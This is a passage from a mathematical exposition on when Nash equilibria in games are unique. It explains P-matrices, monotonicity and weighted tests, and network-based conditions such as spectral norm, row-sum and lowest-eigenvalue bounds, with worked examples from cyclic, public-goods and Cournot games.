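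The simpler conditions hold for a narrower range of c. Goodman's conditions require the total cost of the three players to be convex, which is true only for c between −1/2 and 1. The small-gain condition requires c to be smaller than 1 in absolute value.

At c = 2 the smallest eigenvalue of S is zero, so F is monotone but not strictly monotone. The set of equilibria is therefore convex. With intercepts of 1, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is an equilibrium, and if there were a second one, every point on the segment between them would also be an equilibrium. Near (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) all choices are positive, so any equilibrium there must satisfy Ax = a. Since A has determinant 1 + 2³ = 9, this equation has only one solution, and the equilibrium is still unique.

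When c is above 2, the test fails for every choice of weights. Suppose HA had a positive definite symmetric part for some positive diagonal H, and let λ be an eigenvalue of A with eigenvector v, both possibly complex. Then v*HAv = λ·v*Hv, where v* is the conjugate transpose of v. The left side has a positive real part by assumption, and v*Hv is a positive number, so λ must have a positive real part. In the ring, A has the eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c/2 ± (√3/2)ci. The last two have negative real parts when c is above 2, so no such H exists.

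These eigenvalues also determine what happens when the players gradually move their choices in the direction that lowers their own costs. Rosen proved that under his condition this process converges to the equilibrium from any starting point. With intercepts of 1 and c above 2, it spirals away from the equilibrium, so any condition strong enough to guarantee convergence must fail here. But an unstable equilibrium can still be the only one. At c = 3, everyone choosing 1/4 is an equilibrium, and we can't use strong monotonicity to determine whether there is another.

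## Testing for the P-matrix property when each player picks one number

Strong monotonicity requires a positive sum when each player's change in choice is multiplied by the change in their marginal cost and the products are added up, so one large negative product can outweigh everyone else's positive ones. When each player picks a single number, it is enough for uniqueness that at least one player's product is positive. In a linear-quadratic game, this weaker condition holds exactly when the interaction matrix A is a P-matrix.

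### Three ways to define a P-matrix

For a square matrix A, the following conditions are equivalent:

- Every principal minor of A is positive.
- For every non-zero vector v, at least one of the products vᵢ(Av)ᵢ is positive.
- For every non-zero vector v, there is a diagonal matrix H with positive diagonal entries, which may depend on v, such that v·HAv > 0.

These characterisations go back to a 1962 paper by Fiedler and Pták. People usually compute the principal minors, although there are 2ⁿ − 1 of them for n players. The condition on products is easier to reason with because it involves only signs. Foniok, Fukuda and Klaus use it in *Combinatorial Characterizations of K-matrices* to build a combinatorial generalisation of P-matrices.

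If A is a P-matrix, then for any nonzero joint change v in the players' numbers, at least one product vᵢ(Av)ᵢ is positive. Player i has then either moved up and has a higher marginal cost as a result, or moved down and has a lower one, so the change gives that player a reason to move back.

The condition with H is equivalent to the condition on products. Since v·HAv is the sum of the products, each multiplied by a positive weight hᵢ, a large enough weight on a positive product makes the sum positive. If no product is positive, the sum isn't positive for any choice of weights.

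Two players are enough to show how the minors come in. Let A have rows (1, p) and (q, 1), so that its principal minors are 1, 1 and 1 − pq. Suppose some non-zero v has no positive product. Then neither entry of v is zero, because a player who moves alone has the product vᵢ², which is positive. The two inequalities are therefore

−p·v₁v₂ ≥ v₁² > 0 and −q·v₁v₂ ≥ v₂² > 0.

Multiplying them gives pq ≥ 1, so the determinant is not positive. Conversely, if pq ≥ 1, take v = (p, −1). Then Av = (0, pq − 1), and the products are 0 and 1 − pq, neither of which is positive. In the game with three equilibria from the first section, p = q = 2, and the change (1, −1) lowers the marginal cost of the player who does more and raises the other player's.

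With n players, suppose first that every non-zero v has at least one positive product, and take any principal submatrix B. B has the same property, because we can set the entries of v to zero for all players outside B. If λ is a real eigenvalue of B with eigenvector u, the products are λuᵢ², and one of them is positive, so λ > 0. Non-real eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, each with a positive product. The determinant of B is the product of all its eigenvalues, so it is positive.

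For the converse, suppose a non-zero v has no positive product. Let B be the submatrix for the players who move, and u their part of v. Then (Bu)ᵢ = −dᵢuᵢ for some numbers dᵢ ≥ 0. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, then (B + D)u = 0, so B + D has determinant zero. This determinant equals det B plus terms that multiply some of the dᵢ by a smaller principal minor of B, or by 1 when all the dᵢ appear. If every principal minor were positive, the sum would be positive too, so at least one principal minor is not positive.

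### Why a box holds at most one equilibrium

The condition on products carries over to maps that are not linear. F is a P-function on X if, for every two different profiles x and y in X, at least one player i has

(xᵢ − yᵢ)(Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y)) > 0.

If F(x) = Ax − a, then F(x) − F(y) = A(x − y), so F is a P-function whenever A is a P-matrix.

Suppose that X is a box and that x and y are both equilibria. Consider the profile in which player i chooses yᵢ and everyone else chooses as in x. It belongs to X, so the variational inequality at x gives Fᵢ(x)(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0. Exchanging the roles of x and y gives Fᵢ(y)(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0. Adding the two,

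(xᵢ − yᵢ)(Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y)) ≤ 0 for every player i.

A P-function allows this only if x = y.

The proof uses the fact that X is a box when it changes one coordinate of x and keeps the rest. On a box, the new point stays in the set as long as the new value is within that coordinate's limits. On a disc or a triangle, the new point can fall outside the set, and the variational inequality then bounds only the sum of the products. The proof in the previous section used only that sum, so it worked on any convex set but needed a stronger condition on F. If every player picks one number from their own closed interval, X is automatically a box.

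### Exactly one equilibrium for every intercept vector

For linear-quadratic games with non-negative choices, no test that ignores the intercepts can be sharper than the P-matrix test. Samelson, Thrall and Wesler proved in 1958 that the linear complementarity problem from the first section (w = Ax − a, with x and w non-negative and w·x = 0) has exactly one solution for every intercept vector a if and only if A is a P-matrix. Foniok and colleagues also credit Ingleton and Murty, who found the result independently.

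We have just seen that a P-matrix allows at most one equilibrium. To show that there is one, consider the largest of the products vᵢ(Av)ᵢ. It varies continuously with v and is positive on all vectors of length 1, so on those vectors it has a smallest value η > 0. For a v of any length, the largest product is then at least η‖v‖². Now cap every choice at some high level, so that an equilibrium x exists, and fix any profile z below the cap. No player gains by switching to their part of z, so Fᵢ(x)(xᵢ − zᵢ) ≤ 0 for every i. For the player with the largest product,

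η‖x − z‖² ≤ (Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(z))(xᵢ − zᵢ) ≤ −Fᵢ(z)(xᵢ − zᵢ) ≤ ‖F(z)‖·‖x − z‖.

So x lies within ‖F(z)‖/η of z, however high the cap. If the cap is beyond that distance, it doesn't constrain any player, so x is also an equilibrium without the cap.

If A is not a P-matrix, some intercept vector a gives at least two equilibria. To construct it, we take a non-zero v for which no product vᵢ(Av)ᵢ is positive. Let x be v with its negative entries replaced by zeros, and let y be −v with its negative entries replaced by zeros, so that x − y = v. Define w and w′ from Av in the same way, so that w − w′ = Av. Then Ax − w = Ay − w′, and we let a be this common vector. Wherever xᵢ is positive, vᵢ is positive, so (Av)ᵢ ≤ 0 and wᵢ = 0. Similarly, wᵢ′ = 0 wherever yᵢ is positive. Therefore x and y are different solutions of the complementarity problem for the same a.

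With rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) and v = (1, −1), this recipe gives x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1) and a = (1, 1), which is the earlier game with three equilibria. With rows (1, −2) and (−2, 1), v = (1, 1) gives no positive product. The recipe then gives a = (−1, −1), with equilibria at (1, 1) and (0, 0), because each player finds effort worthwhile only if the other makes some. The first section showed that the same matrix with intercepts of 1 has no equilibrium. Upper limits on the choices do not restore uniqueness, since we can scale v down until both equilibria fit under any positive cap.

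*A Partition Theorem for Euclidean n-Space*, by Samelson and colleagues, gives the geometry that explains these examples. Since a = Ax − w, each player contributes one vector to a. An active player i contributes a non-negative multiple of column i of A, and an inactive one contributes a non-negative multiple of minus the i-th unit vector. So for each set of active players, the intercept vectors a for which that set gives an equilibrium form a cone. A is a P-matrix exactly when these 2ⁿ cones fill the whole space and meet only at their boundaries.

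With two players and weights of 1/2, the four cones fill the plane and overlap only along their edges. With weights of 2, three of the cones overlap where both intercepts are positive and neither is more than twice the other, such as at (1, 1). With weights of −2, no cone contains an intercept vector with two positive entries, while two cones contain (−1, −1).

In this sense the test is necessary as well as sufficient, so an analyst who knows the interactions but not the intercepts cannot replace it with a weaker one. A game that fails the test can still have a unique equilibrium at its own intercepts, as in Arefizadeh and Nedić's example, where the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) and both intercepts are zero. Murty and Tamir showed that checking a finite list of intercept vectors is enough to recognise a P-matrix, and Kostreva (1982), in *Finite test sets and P-matrices*, found a shorter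 list whose vectors are easier to test.

### Public goods and complementary efforts

Naghizadeh and Liu apply the theorem to their public goods games, where A = I + G for a matrix G of weights. The benefit functions and costs of effort affect only the intercepts. The game therefore has exactly one Nash equilibrium for every choice of benefit functions and costs if and only if I + G is a P-matrix. For two agents, I + G is a P-matrix exactly when the product of the two weights is below 1.

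Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014) had used potential games to show that a positive definite I + G is sufficient for a unique equilibrium on a symmetric network. Because a symmetric P-matrix is positive definite, Naghizadeh and Liu conclude that this condition is also necessary for the equilibrium to be unique for all intercepts. On asymmetric networks, A can be a P-matrix without being positive definite, so their P-matrix condition covers more games than the earlier one.

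The tests are simpler for games of strategic complements, where no off-diagonal entry of A is positive. By a theorem of Fiedler and Pták that Foniok and colleagues restate, such a matrix is a P-matrix if and only if some x ≥ 0 makes every entry of Ax positive. An equivalent condition is that A has an inverse with no negative entries. A P-matrix with no positive off-diagonal entries is called a K-matrix.

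In the game, if all players raise their choices in proportion to the vector x, every player's marginal cost rises, so the players cannot keep driving one another's choices up indefinitely. When a is non-negative, the equilibrium is A⁻¹a, which is non-negative and solves Ax = a. Because A⁻¹ has no negative entries, raising one player's intercept never lowers any player's choice.

If a game of complements has an equilibrium for every intercept vector, each of those equilibria is unique, although existence and uniqueness need separate arguments in general. When all intercepts are 1, Ax = a + w is at least 1 in every entry at the equilibrium. So A is a P-matrix, which guarantees uniqueness for every intercept vector. Naghizadeh and Liu state this result for their public goods games. Games of substitutes, by contrast, always have an equilibrium but can easily have several.

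### When the interaction matrix varies

If costs are not quadratic, A depends on the profile. Suppose it is a P-matrix at every point of a box. F(x) − F(y) equals the average of A along the segment from y to x, times x − y. The proof for positive definite matrices does not carry over, because an average of P-matrices need not be a P-matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) both have all principal minors equal to 1, but their average has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) and determinant −3.

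The conclusion is still true. Gale and Nikaido proved in 1965 that a map whose matrix of derivatives is a P-matrix throughout a box never takes the same value twice there. Moré and Rheinboldt (1973) developed the theory of P-functions, which includes the corresponding result that such a map is a P-function. The game therefore has at most one equilibrium, by the argument for boxes.

The proof uses a descent instead of averaging. It relies on the fact that a P-matrix always has a joint change that lowers every player's choice and every player's marginal cost. Such a change can be found by solving the complementarity problem with all intercepts equal to 1. The solution x has Ax ≥ 1 in every entry, and slightly increasing any zero entries of x makes x positive while keeping Ax positive. The change −x then lowers every choice and every marginal cost. Foniok and colleagues show that a matrix is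 a P-matrix exactly when, for every pattern of rises and falls across the players, some joint change moves each player's choice and marginal cost in the direction the pattern assigns to that player.

Suppose that x and y are different profiles and that the product (xᵢ − yᵢ)(Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y)) is not positive for any player i. We hold fixed the players who choose the same number in both profiles. Among the others, we reverse the scale of each player whose number is smaller in x than in y. Reversing a player's scale changes the sign of one row and the matching column of A but leaves every principal minor unchanged. After these reversals, xᵢ > yᵢ and Fᵢ(x) ≤ Fᵢ(y) for every remaining player.

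We choose z to be the profile with the smallest total among those between y and x, other than y itself, that satisfy Fᵢ(z) ≤ Fᵢ(y) for all these players. Such a profile exists because profiles very close to y do not qualify. A is a P-matrix at y, so any small upward move from y raises at least one player's marginal cost. If z is above y in every coordinate, a small step from z that lowers all choices and all marginal costs leads to a qualifying profile with a smaller total, a contradiction. If z equals y in some coordinates, we hold those players fixed as well and repeat the argument with fewer players. The number of players cannot shrink forever, so x and y cannot exist. Every profile in this argument lies between y and x, so a box that contains x and y contains all of them.

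### Existence on unbounded sets

If the box is bounded and the costs are convex, an equilibrium exists, and it is unique if A is a P-matrix at every point. If the box is unbounded, there may be no equilibrium. For example, the one-player game with cost e^(−x) has none if x has no upper bound, even though A = e^(−x) is a P-matrix at every x.

We can add the requirement used in the existence proof for linear-quadratic games, that there is a fixed η > 0 such that, for any two profiles x and y, the largest product (xᵢ − yᵢ)(Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y)) is at least η‖x − y‖². A map F with this property is called a uniform P-function, and it gives exactly one equilibrium on any closed box. Parise and Ozdaglar introduced the uniform P-matrix condition on the derivatives of F to guarantee this property.

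To state it, choose n points in X, one for each player, and build a matrix whose row i is row i of A at the i-th point. Call this a mixed matrix. The condition requires two positive constants, η and M, such that for every mixed matrix B and every vector v there is a positive diagonal matrix H with no entry above M and

v·HBv ≥ η‖v‖².

Without the limit M, scaling up H could make η arbitrarily large, because the left side grows in proportion to H. In the game with cost e^(−x), H would have to grow like e^x to keep the left side above a fixed multiple of v². It would then exceed M, so the condition fails.

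The rows come from different points because the mean value theorem is applied to each player separately. For player i, Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y) equals row i of A at some point on the segment between x and y, multiplied by x − y, and that point generally differs from player to player. Stacking the rows gives F(x) − F(y) = B(x − y) for a mixed matrix B. With v = x − y, the condition makes the weighted sum of the n products at least η‖v‖², so at least one weighted product is at least η‖v‖²/n. Since its weight is at most M, the unweighted product is at least η‖v‖²/(nM), and F is therefore a uniform P-function.

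Mixing rows makes the condition stronger than requiring a P-matrix at each point. Suppose A has rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) at one profile, and rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) at another. Both are P-matrices, but one mixed matrix has rows (1, 4) and (4, 1) and determinant −15, so it is not. Parise and Ozdaglar left open whether the mixing is necessary, or whether uniform constants for A at each single profile would be enough. The question does not arise in a linear-quadratic game, because every mixed matrix equals A. Every P-matrix then satisfies the condition, because the weights can be chosen to favour a product that is already at least η‖v‖².

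Arefizadeh and Nedić prove that the uniform condition, among others, makes each player's cost strongly convex in that player's own choice. When each player picks one number, the proof is short. Let v have a 1 for player i and zeros elsewhere, and take all rows from the same profile x. The condition becomes hᵢAᵢᵢ(x) ≥ η with hᵢ ≤ M, so the second derivative Aᵢᵢ(x) is at least η/M everywhere.

The constant of a uniform P-function also limits how far the equilibrium can move. Parise and Ozdaglar compare the equilibria of two games with slightly different parameters. When only the intercepts change, from a to a′, their argument starts as the proof on a box did. If x and y are the old and new equilibria, adding the two inequalities for player i now gives

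(xᵢ − yᵢ)(Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y)) ≤ (xᵢ − yᵢ)(aᵢ − aᵢ′),

where F is the gradient map of the original game. For some player, the left side is at least η‖x − y‖², where η is now the constant of F as a uniform P-function. Hence the equilibrium moves by at most ‖a − a′‖/η, and small errors in the intercepts cannot produce a jump.

### From positive definite matrices to P-matrices

A passes each of the tests so far if v·HAv is positive for every non-zero v. The tests differ in how freely one may choose the players' weights in H.

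| Condition on A | Allowed weights H | Example that fails the condition above |
|---|---|---|
| Positive definite | equal weights | |
| Positive definite after weighting | one choice of H for all v | rows (1, 3) and (0.2, 1) |
| P-matrix | a different H for each v | cyclic game with c = 3 |

Every positive definite matrix is thus positive definite under some weighting, and every matrix that is positive definite under some weighting is a P-matrix. The examples show that both converses are false.

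Two games from Parise and Ozdaglar show how easily the unweighted test can reject a game with only one equilibrium. In one, five players each respond with strength 0.9 to a sixth, who responds to nobody. The symmetric part of A has a smallest eigenvalue of 1 − 0.45√5, or about −0.006, so F is not monotone. Yet if we list the sixth player first, A has zeros above its diagonal and ones on it, so every principal minor is 1. The same reasoning applies whenever we can order the players so that each responds only to earlier ones, however strong the responses. (In this game, a weight of 1.02 on the sixth player would also have been enough.)

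In the other game, ten players each respond to the total of everyone else's choices, nine of them with strength 0.1 and one with strength 0.9. The smallest eigenvalue of A's symmetric part is about −0.15. Dividing each player's row of A by their strength gives a symmetric positive definite matrix, so A is a P-matrix here too.

Weights that work for every v are worth finding when they exist, because Rosen's condition does not require a box and also ensures that gradual adjustment converges. With two players, weights exist exactly when pq < 1, which is also the condition for a P-matrix. With complements, weights exist for every K-matrix by a theorem of Plemmons, which Parise and Ozdaglar use in a convergence proof. The P-matrix test can therefore accept more games than the weighted test only when there are at least three players and at least one positive off-diagonal entry.

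### The cyclic game

For the three-player ring, the matrix A has rows (1, 0, c), (c, 1, 0) and (0, c, 1). The principal minor for each single player is 1, and so is the minor for each pair, because only one of the two players responds to the other. The determinant is 1 + c³. A is therefore a P-matrix exactly when c is above −1, and for every such c the game has one equilibrium, whatever the intercepts. At c = 3 with intercepts of 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1/4, although no weighting makes A positive definite.

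The condition on products shows why strong substitution does not break the P-matrix property here. With c positive, suppose a nonzero joint change v has no positive product, so that vᵢ(vᵢ + c·vᵢ₋₁) ≤ 0 for each player. If one player does not move, the next cannot move either, and so on round the ring, which would make v zero. So every player moves, each in the opposite direction from the one before. Going round three players reverses the direction three times, so the first player would have to move both up and down. This is impossible, so no such v exists, however large c is.

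In a ring of four, the directions can alternate around the ring. The determinant is 1 − c⁴, so the test fails once c reaches 1. When the intercepts are 1 and c is above 1, there is an equilibrium in which everyone chooses 1/(1 + c), and there are two more, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), in which alternate players choose 0. At c = 1, these all belong to a continuum of equilibria (t, 1 − t, t, 1 − t), with t anywhere from 0 to 1. For larger rings with positive c, the test passes for every c if the number of players is odd, and fails once c reaches 1 if it is even.

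When c is negative, the choices are complements and no reversal takes place, so all three players can move up together. The P-matrix test then fails whenever c ≤ −1. At c = −1 with zero intercepts, any equal choices (t, t, t) with t ≥ 0 form an equilibrium. At c = −2 with intercepts of −1, both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are equilibria. The test for strong monotonicity also fails whenever c ≤ −1. For complements in general, the P-matrix test is guaranteed to agree only with the weighted test, but the three players in the ring are in identical positions, so equal weights work whenever any weights do, and the unweighted test agrees too.

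The eigenvalues show how far the ring is from the games that pass Rosen's test. Kellogg proved in 1972 that every eigenvalue of an n-by-n P-matrix makes an angle of less than 180° − 180°/n with the positive real axis. For two players the limit is 90°, so all eigenvalues have positive real parts. For three it is 120°, so eigenvalues can have negative real parts, as two of the ring's do when c is above 2. The angles of those two approach 120° as c grows.

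The same argument works when the responses are nonlinear. Suppose player i's marginal cost is xᵢ + φᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) − aᵢ, where each φᵢ is a smooth function whose slope always lies between 0 and some constant C. The mixed matrices then have the same pattern as before, with possibly different slopes c₁, c₂ and c₃ in place of c. Their smaller principal minors are 1 and their determinant is 1 + c₁c₂c₃, so they are all P-matrices. Because the slopes stay between 0 and C, the same η works for all of them. F is therefore a uniform P-function, and the ring has exactly one equilibrium even though the choices have no upper limit.

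## Reading uniqueness off a network of interactions

In many games each player responds to a weighted sum of a few other players' choices, such as those of friends, neighbouring towns or competing firms. An analyst may know who affects whom but have only rough bounds on how strongly. Parise and Ozdaglar give three tests for this case, each comparing two numbers that describe the players' costs with one that describes the network. The tests show how strong the interactions can be before a second equilibrium becomes possible.

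### Own curvature, interaction strength and the network

A matrix G with no negative entries and zeros on its diagonal describes the network. Its entry Gᵢⱼ is the weight that player i puts on player j, and the links may run one way. Player i's cost depends on their own choice xᵢ, here a single number, and on the aggregate zᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼxⱼ. Differentiating the marginal costs then gives

A = D + KG.

The diagonal matrix D holds each player's own curvature. K is also diagonal, and its entry Kᵢ is the rate at which player i's marginal cost rises with zᵢ. Positive entries in K mean strategic substitutes and negative entries mean complements. Both D and K may vary with the profile.

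Let κ₁ be the smallest own curvature of any player at any profile, and κ₂ the largest size of any Kᵢ. All three tests have the form

κ₁ > κ₂·w(G),

where w(G) is some measure of the network. In a linear-quadratic game we can scale the costs so that every own curvature is 1, and the test then puts a ceiling of 1/w(G) on the strength of interaction.

One choice of w(G) is the spectral norm ‖G‖₂, the largest factor by which G can stretch a vector. For any joint change v, own curvature contributes at least κ₁‖v‖² to v·Av, and the interactions subtract at most κ₂‖G‖₂‖v‖². So if κ₁ > κ₂‖G‖₂, F is strongly monotone with constant κ₁ − κ₂‖G‖₂. This condition applies to any network and any mixture of substitutes and complements.

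Another choice is the largest row sum ‖G‖∞, which is the largest total weight that any one player puts on the others. To see why it works, take any non-zero v and let i be the player who moves furthest. The others' moves change zᵢ by at most ‖G‖∞|vᵢ|, so

vᵢ(Av)ᵢ ≥ (κ₁ − κ₂‖G‖∞)vᵢ².

If κ₁ > κ₂‖G‖∞, this product is positive and A is a P-matrix. The argument uses only row i of A, so it also covers the mixed matrices of the previous section. Because vᵢ² is also at least ‖v‖²/n, F is a uniform P-function, and the game therefore has exactly one equilibrium on any closed box. For linear best replies, Naghizadeh and Liu derive the same test from their P-matrix theorem and credit it to two earlier papers. Parise and Ozdaglar extend it to nonlinear replies and to players who choose several quantities.

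The remaining measure is the size of the lowest eigenvalue, |λmin(G)|, and it requires a symmetric network. The eigenvalues of a symmetric G are real and add up to zero, because the diagonal of G is zero, so if there are any links at all the lowest one is negative. Suppose the choices are substitutes and all players have the same strength κ₂. Then

v·Av ≥ κ₁‖v‖² + κ₂v·Gv ≥ (κ₁ − κ₂|λmin(G)|)‖v‖²,

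and F is strongly monotone if the test passes.

If the strengths differ between players but are all positive, we can divide row i of A by Kᵢ to get the symmetric matrix K⁻¹D + G, whose smallest eigenvalue is at least κ₁/κ₂ − |λmin(G)|. If the test passes, this matrix is positive definite, so A is a P-matrix. If the strengths are also constant, K⁻¹ gives the same player weights at every profile, so Rosen's weighted condition holds. If the strengths vary with the profile, the weights do too, and only the P-matrix property is certain.

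Parise and Ozdaglar show that the game then has exactly one equilibrium, provided the strengths stay above some positive number. Without that lower bound, the game has at most one equilibrium. An equilibrium exists if every strategy set has a lower limit, because no player ever wants more than their best reply to their neighbours' lowest choices.

### How the measures compare

On a symmetric network, |λmin(G)| ≤ ‖G‖₂ ≤ ‖G‖∞, so the row-sum test is redundant and, for substitutes, the lowest-eigenvalue test establishes uniqueness over the widest range of interaction strengths.

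When links are one-way, the row-sum test can pass where the spectral-norm test fails. The six-player game from the previous section, where five players respond to a sixth with strength 0.9, is a one-way star. Every row of G sums to 1 or 0, so the row-sum test passes with a margin of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The spectral norm is √5, and 0.9·√5 is about 2.01, so the spectral-norm test fails. It must fail because passing would imply that F is monotone, and F is not monotone in this game. In a one-way star of N players, the spectral norm is √(N − 1), which grows without limit as N increases, while the largest row sum stays at 1.

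The row sum measures only the influence a player receives, whereas the spectral norm also depends on the influence a player exerts. If we reverse the arrows in the star, so that one player responds to five others, the spectral norm is still √5 but the largest row sum is 5. The spectral-norm test is then satisfied for strengths up to about 0.45, and the row-sum test only up to 0.2.

Parise and Ozdaglar also give a network with a "trend setter", a player who influences the rest much more than anyone else does. The network's spectral norm is 1.7437 and its largest row sum is 1.2. If the choices are complements, the spectral norm guarantees a single equilibrium for interaction strengths below 0.5735, and the row sum guarantees one for strengths below 0.8333.

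The spectral radius ρ(G), the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of G, gives a sharper test because it never exceeds either norm. The contraction condition of Bracale and Michailidis holds whenever κ₁ > κ₂ρ(G), so every game that passes either norm test also satisfies it. For complements with own curvature 1 and a common strength δ, Naghizadeh and Liu prove that an equilibrium exists for every intercept vector if and only if δρ(G) < 1, and that the equilibrium is then unique. The exact threshold for δ in the trend-setter network is therefore 1/ρ(G), which is at least 0.8333.

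The norms remain useful when the analyst can bound the weights but doesn't know them exactly. The spectral norm also gives strong monotonicity, which the spectral radius does not. This distinction disappears in symmetric networks of complements, where Bracale and Michailidis show that their contraction condition coincides with the test on the symmetric part of A.

The table compares the measures on four-player networks that Parise and Ozdaglar use, with every link given a weight of 1.

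| Network | Spectral norm | Largest row sum | Spectral radius | Size of lowest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (everyone linked to everyone) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Square with two-way links | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One-way links, each player responding to two others | 2.29 | 2 | 2 | does not apply |
| One-way star | 1.73 | 1 | 0 | does not apply |

### Why the sign of the interaction matters

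The complete network shows how far apart substitutes and complements can be. With N players, G has the eigenvalue N − 1 for the direction in which everyone moves equally, and −1 for every direction in which the moves add up to zero. With own curvature 1 and strength δ, the eigenvalues of A are therefore:

| | Everyone moves together | Moves add up to zero | Positive definite when |
|---|---|---|---|
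| Substitutes, A = I + δG | 1 + (N − 1)δ | 1 − δ | δ < 1 |
| Complements, A = I − δG | 1 − (N − 1)δ | 1 + δ | δ < 1/(N − 1) |

With substitutes, instability arises when players move in opposite directions, and the lowest eigenvalue of G measures how strongly the network reinforces such moves. With complements, it arises when players move in the same direction, so the largest eigenvalue matters instead. Since A = I − δG in this case, the largest eigenvalue of G gives the smallest eigenvalue of A.

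For substitutes on the complete network, the limit does not depend on the number of players. Suppose all intercepts are 1 and one player does a full unit while everyone else does nothing. If δ is below 1, this is not an equilibrium, because an idle player would want to add 1 − δ. At δ = 1, each player cares only about the total, so any division of one unit among them is an equilibrium. Above 1, there are at least N equilibria, one for each player working alone.

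If we scale each firm's own curvature to 1, linear Cournot competition is the case δ = 1/2, so it passes the lowest-eigenvalue test for any number of firms. With ten firms, that test leaves a margin of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both norm tests give a margin of 1 − 0.5·9 = −3.5, because they treat substitutes as complements.

Using the lowest eigenvalue for complements leads to the opposite error. Parise and Ozdaglar give the example of a complete network with complements of strength 1/(N − 1) and intercepts of zero. The game appears to pass the lowest-eigenvalue test when N > 2, because 1 − 1/(N − 1) is positive. But each player's best reply is the average of the others' choices, so every profile in which all players choose the same non-negative number is an equilibrium. The correct test uses the largest eigenvalue, which gives a margin of zero.

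### From eigenvalues back to walks in the network

The condition for complements goes back to Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, which studies games where linked players' choices are complements while a uniform substitution effect operates among all players. After scaling, the interaction matrix is

A = I + θ11ᵀ − δG, with θ ≥ 0.

The term θ11ᵀ adds θ(v₁ + … + vₙ)² to v·Av, which never lowers it. On a symmetric network, A is therefore positive definite whenever δ times the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1. That eigenvalue equals the spectral norm, so Parise and Ozdaglar's test gives the same condition.

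If all intercepts equal a and T is the total of everyone's choices, the equilibrium satisfies (I − δG)x = (a − θT)1. It is therefore proportional to

(I − δG)⁻¹1 = 1 + δG1 + δ²G²1 + …

In an unweighted network, the entries of Gᵏ1 count the walks of length k that start at each player. Summing these counts over all k, with weight δᵏ, gives each player's Bonacich centrality, a measure of network position from sociology. Ballester and colleagues show that equilibrium choices are proportional to this centrality. The series converges exactly when δρ(G) < 1. Otherwise, longer walks carry so much weight that the players' encouragement of one another grows without limit.

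For substitutes, the same expansion has alternating signs. As Naghizadeh and Liu explain, an increase by a neighbour lowers a player's effort, while an increase by a neighbour's neighbour lowers the neighbour's effort and so raises the player's own. In the complete network, walks of both odd and even length connect every pair, and their effects partly cancel. In a bipartite network, players form two groups with links only between the groups, so walks between members of the same group have even length and walks between members of different groups have odd length. An increase by one player therefore raises effort in that player's group and lowers it in the other, with no cancellation, and |λmin(G)| equals the spectral norm.

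For substitutes of strength δ on a symmetric network, the condition of Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours amounts to δ|λmin(G)| < 1. Allouch (2015), in *On the private provision of public goods on networks*, reports their finding that the lowest eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, and the condition therefore strictest, when the players form two groups of almost equal size with every possible link between them. With N players in two equal groups, λmin(G) is −N/2, so δ must be below 2/N.

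Adding links between substitutes can therefore remove equilibria. In the two-way square with strength 0.75 and intercepts of 1, players at opposite corners can do one unit each while the other two do nothing, because each idle player's two active neighbours contribute a weighted effort of 1.5, which exceeds the intercept. Exchanging the roles gives another equilibrium. Linking the opposite corners completes the network, which then passes the test because 0.75 is below 1. The two active players are now neighbours and each wants to cut back to 0.25, so neither equilibrium survives. Among complements, new links never lower the largest eigenvalue, so they never make the test easier to pass.

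### Nonlinear best replies

Since κ₁ and κ₂ are bounds over all profiles, the tests don't require quadratic costs. Allouch studies consumers who divide their income between a private good and a public good that they share with their neighbours. If consumer i has income Wᵢ and the neighbours provide zᵢ, the consumer behaves like someone with income Wᵢ + zᵢ and wants a total of gᵢ(Wᵢ + zᵢ) of the public good. Their own provision is

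max(0, gᵢ(Wᵢ + zᵢ) − zᵢ).

When neighbours provide one more unit, an active consumer provides 1 − gᵢ′ less, where gᵢ′ is the share of extra income that goes to the public good. The cost ½xᵢ² − (gᵢ(Wᵢ + zᵢ) − zᵢ)xᵢ gives the same best replies, with own curvature 1 and strength 1 − gᵢ′. Allouch proves that there is exactly one equilibrium under an assumption called network normality,

1 + 1/λmin(G) < gᵢ′ < 1 for every consumer.

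This puts the strength between 0 and 1/|λmin(G)|, so it matches the lowest-eigenvalue test except in borderline cases. On the complete network it requires only that consumers spend part of any extra income on each good, the condition Bergstrom, Blume and Varian had used for a public good shared by everyone.

The condition is stricter on other networks. In a two-way star with one consumer at the centre and three around it, λmin(G) = −√3, so the share gᵢ′ must exceed about 0.42. Consumers who always spend half their income on the public good meet this condition. Adding a fourth consumer around the centre lowers λmin(G) to −2 and raises the threshold to 0.5, so these consumers no longer meet it because their share is exactly 0.5.

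Allouch calls this narrowing the main limitation of the uniqueness result, but gives a large family of networks that avoid it. Suppose each consumer belongs to two clubs and shares the good with the other members of both. The consumers then correspond to the links of another network whose nodes are the clubs. If the matrix B records which consumer belongs to which club, then G + 2I = BᵀB, which has no negative eigenvalues. So λmin(G) is at least −2 however many consumers there are, and any share above one half is enough.

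In some games a player's response changes direction. Parise and Ozdaglar model races in which close competition spurs players on but strong rivals discourage them. In their numerical case each player chooses an effort between 1 and 5, the weights on the neighbours add up to 1, and the best reply is

min(5, 1 + s·zᵢ(5 − zᵢ)).

Below the cap, its slope is s(5 − 2zᵢ), which falls from 3s to −5s. The lowest-eigenvalue test does not apply because K has no fixed sign. The row-sum test uses the steepest slope, 5s in absolute value, and guarantees exactly one equilibrium for s below 0.2.

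With two players there is only one equilibrium until s reaches about 0.4866. At that value both choose an effort of about 3.5, where the slope of the best reply is −1. Beyond it two more equilibria appear, in which one player works hard and the other does little. The test shows uniqueness only up to 0.2 because it allows for the slope at an effort of 5, far from what the players choose.

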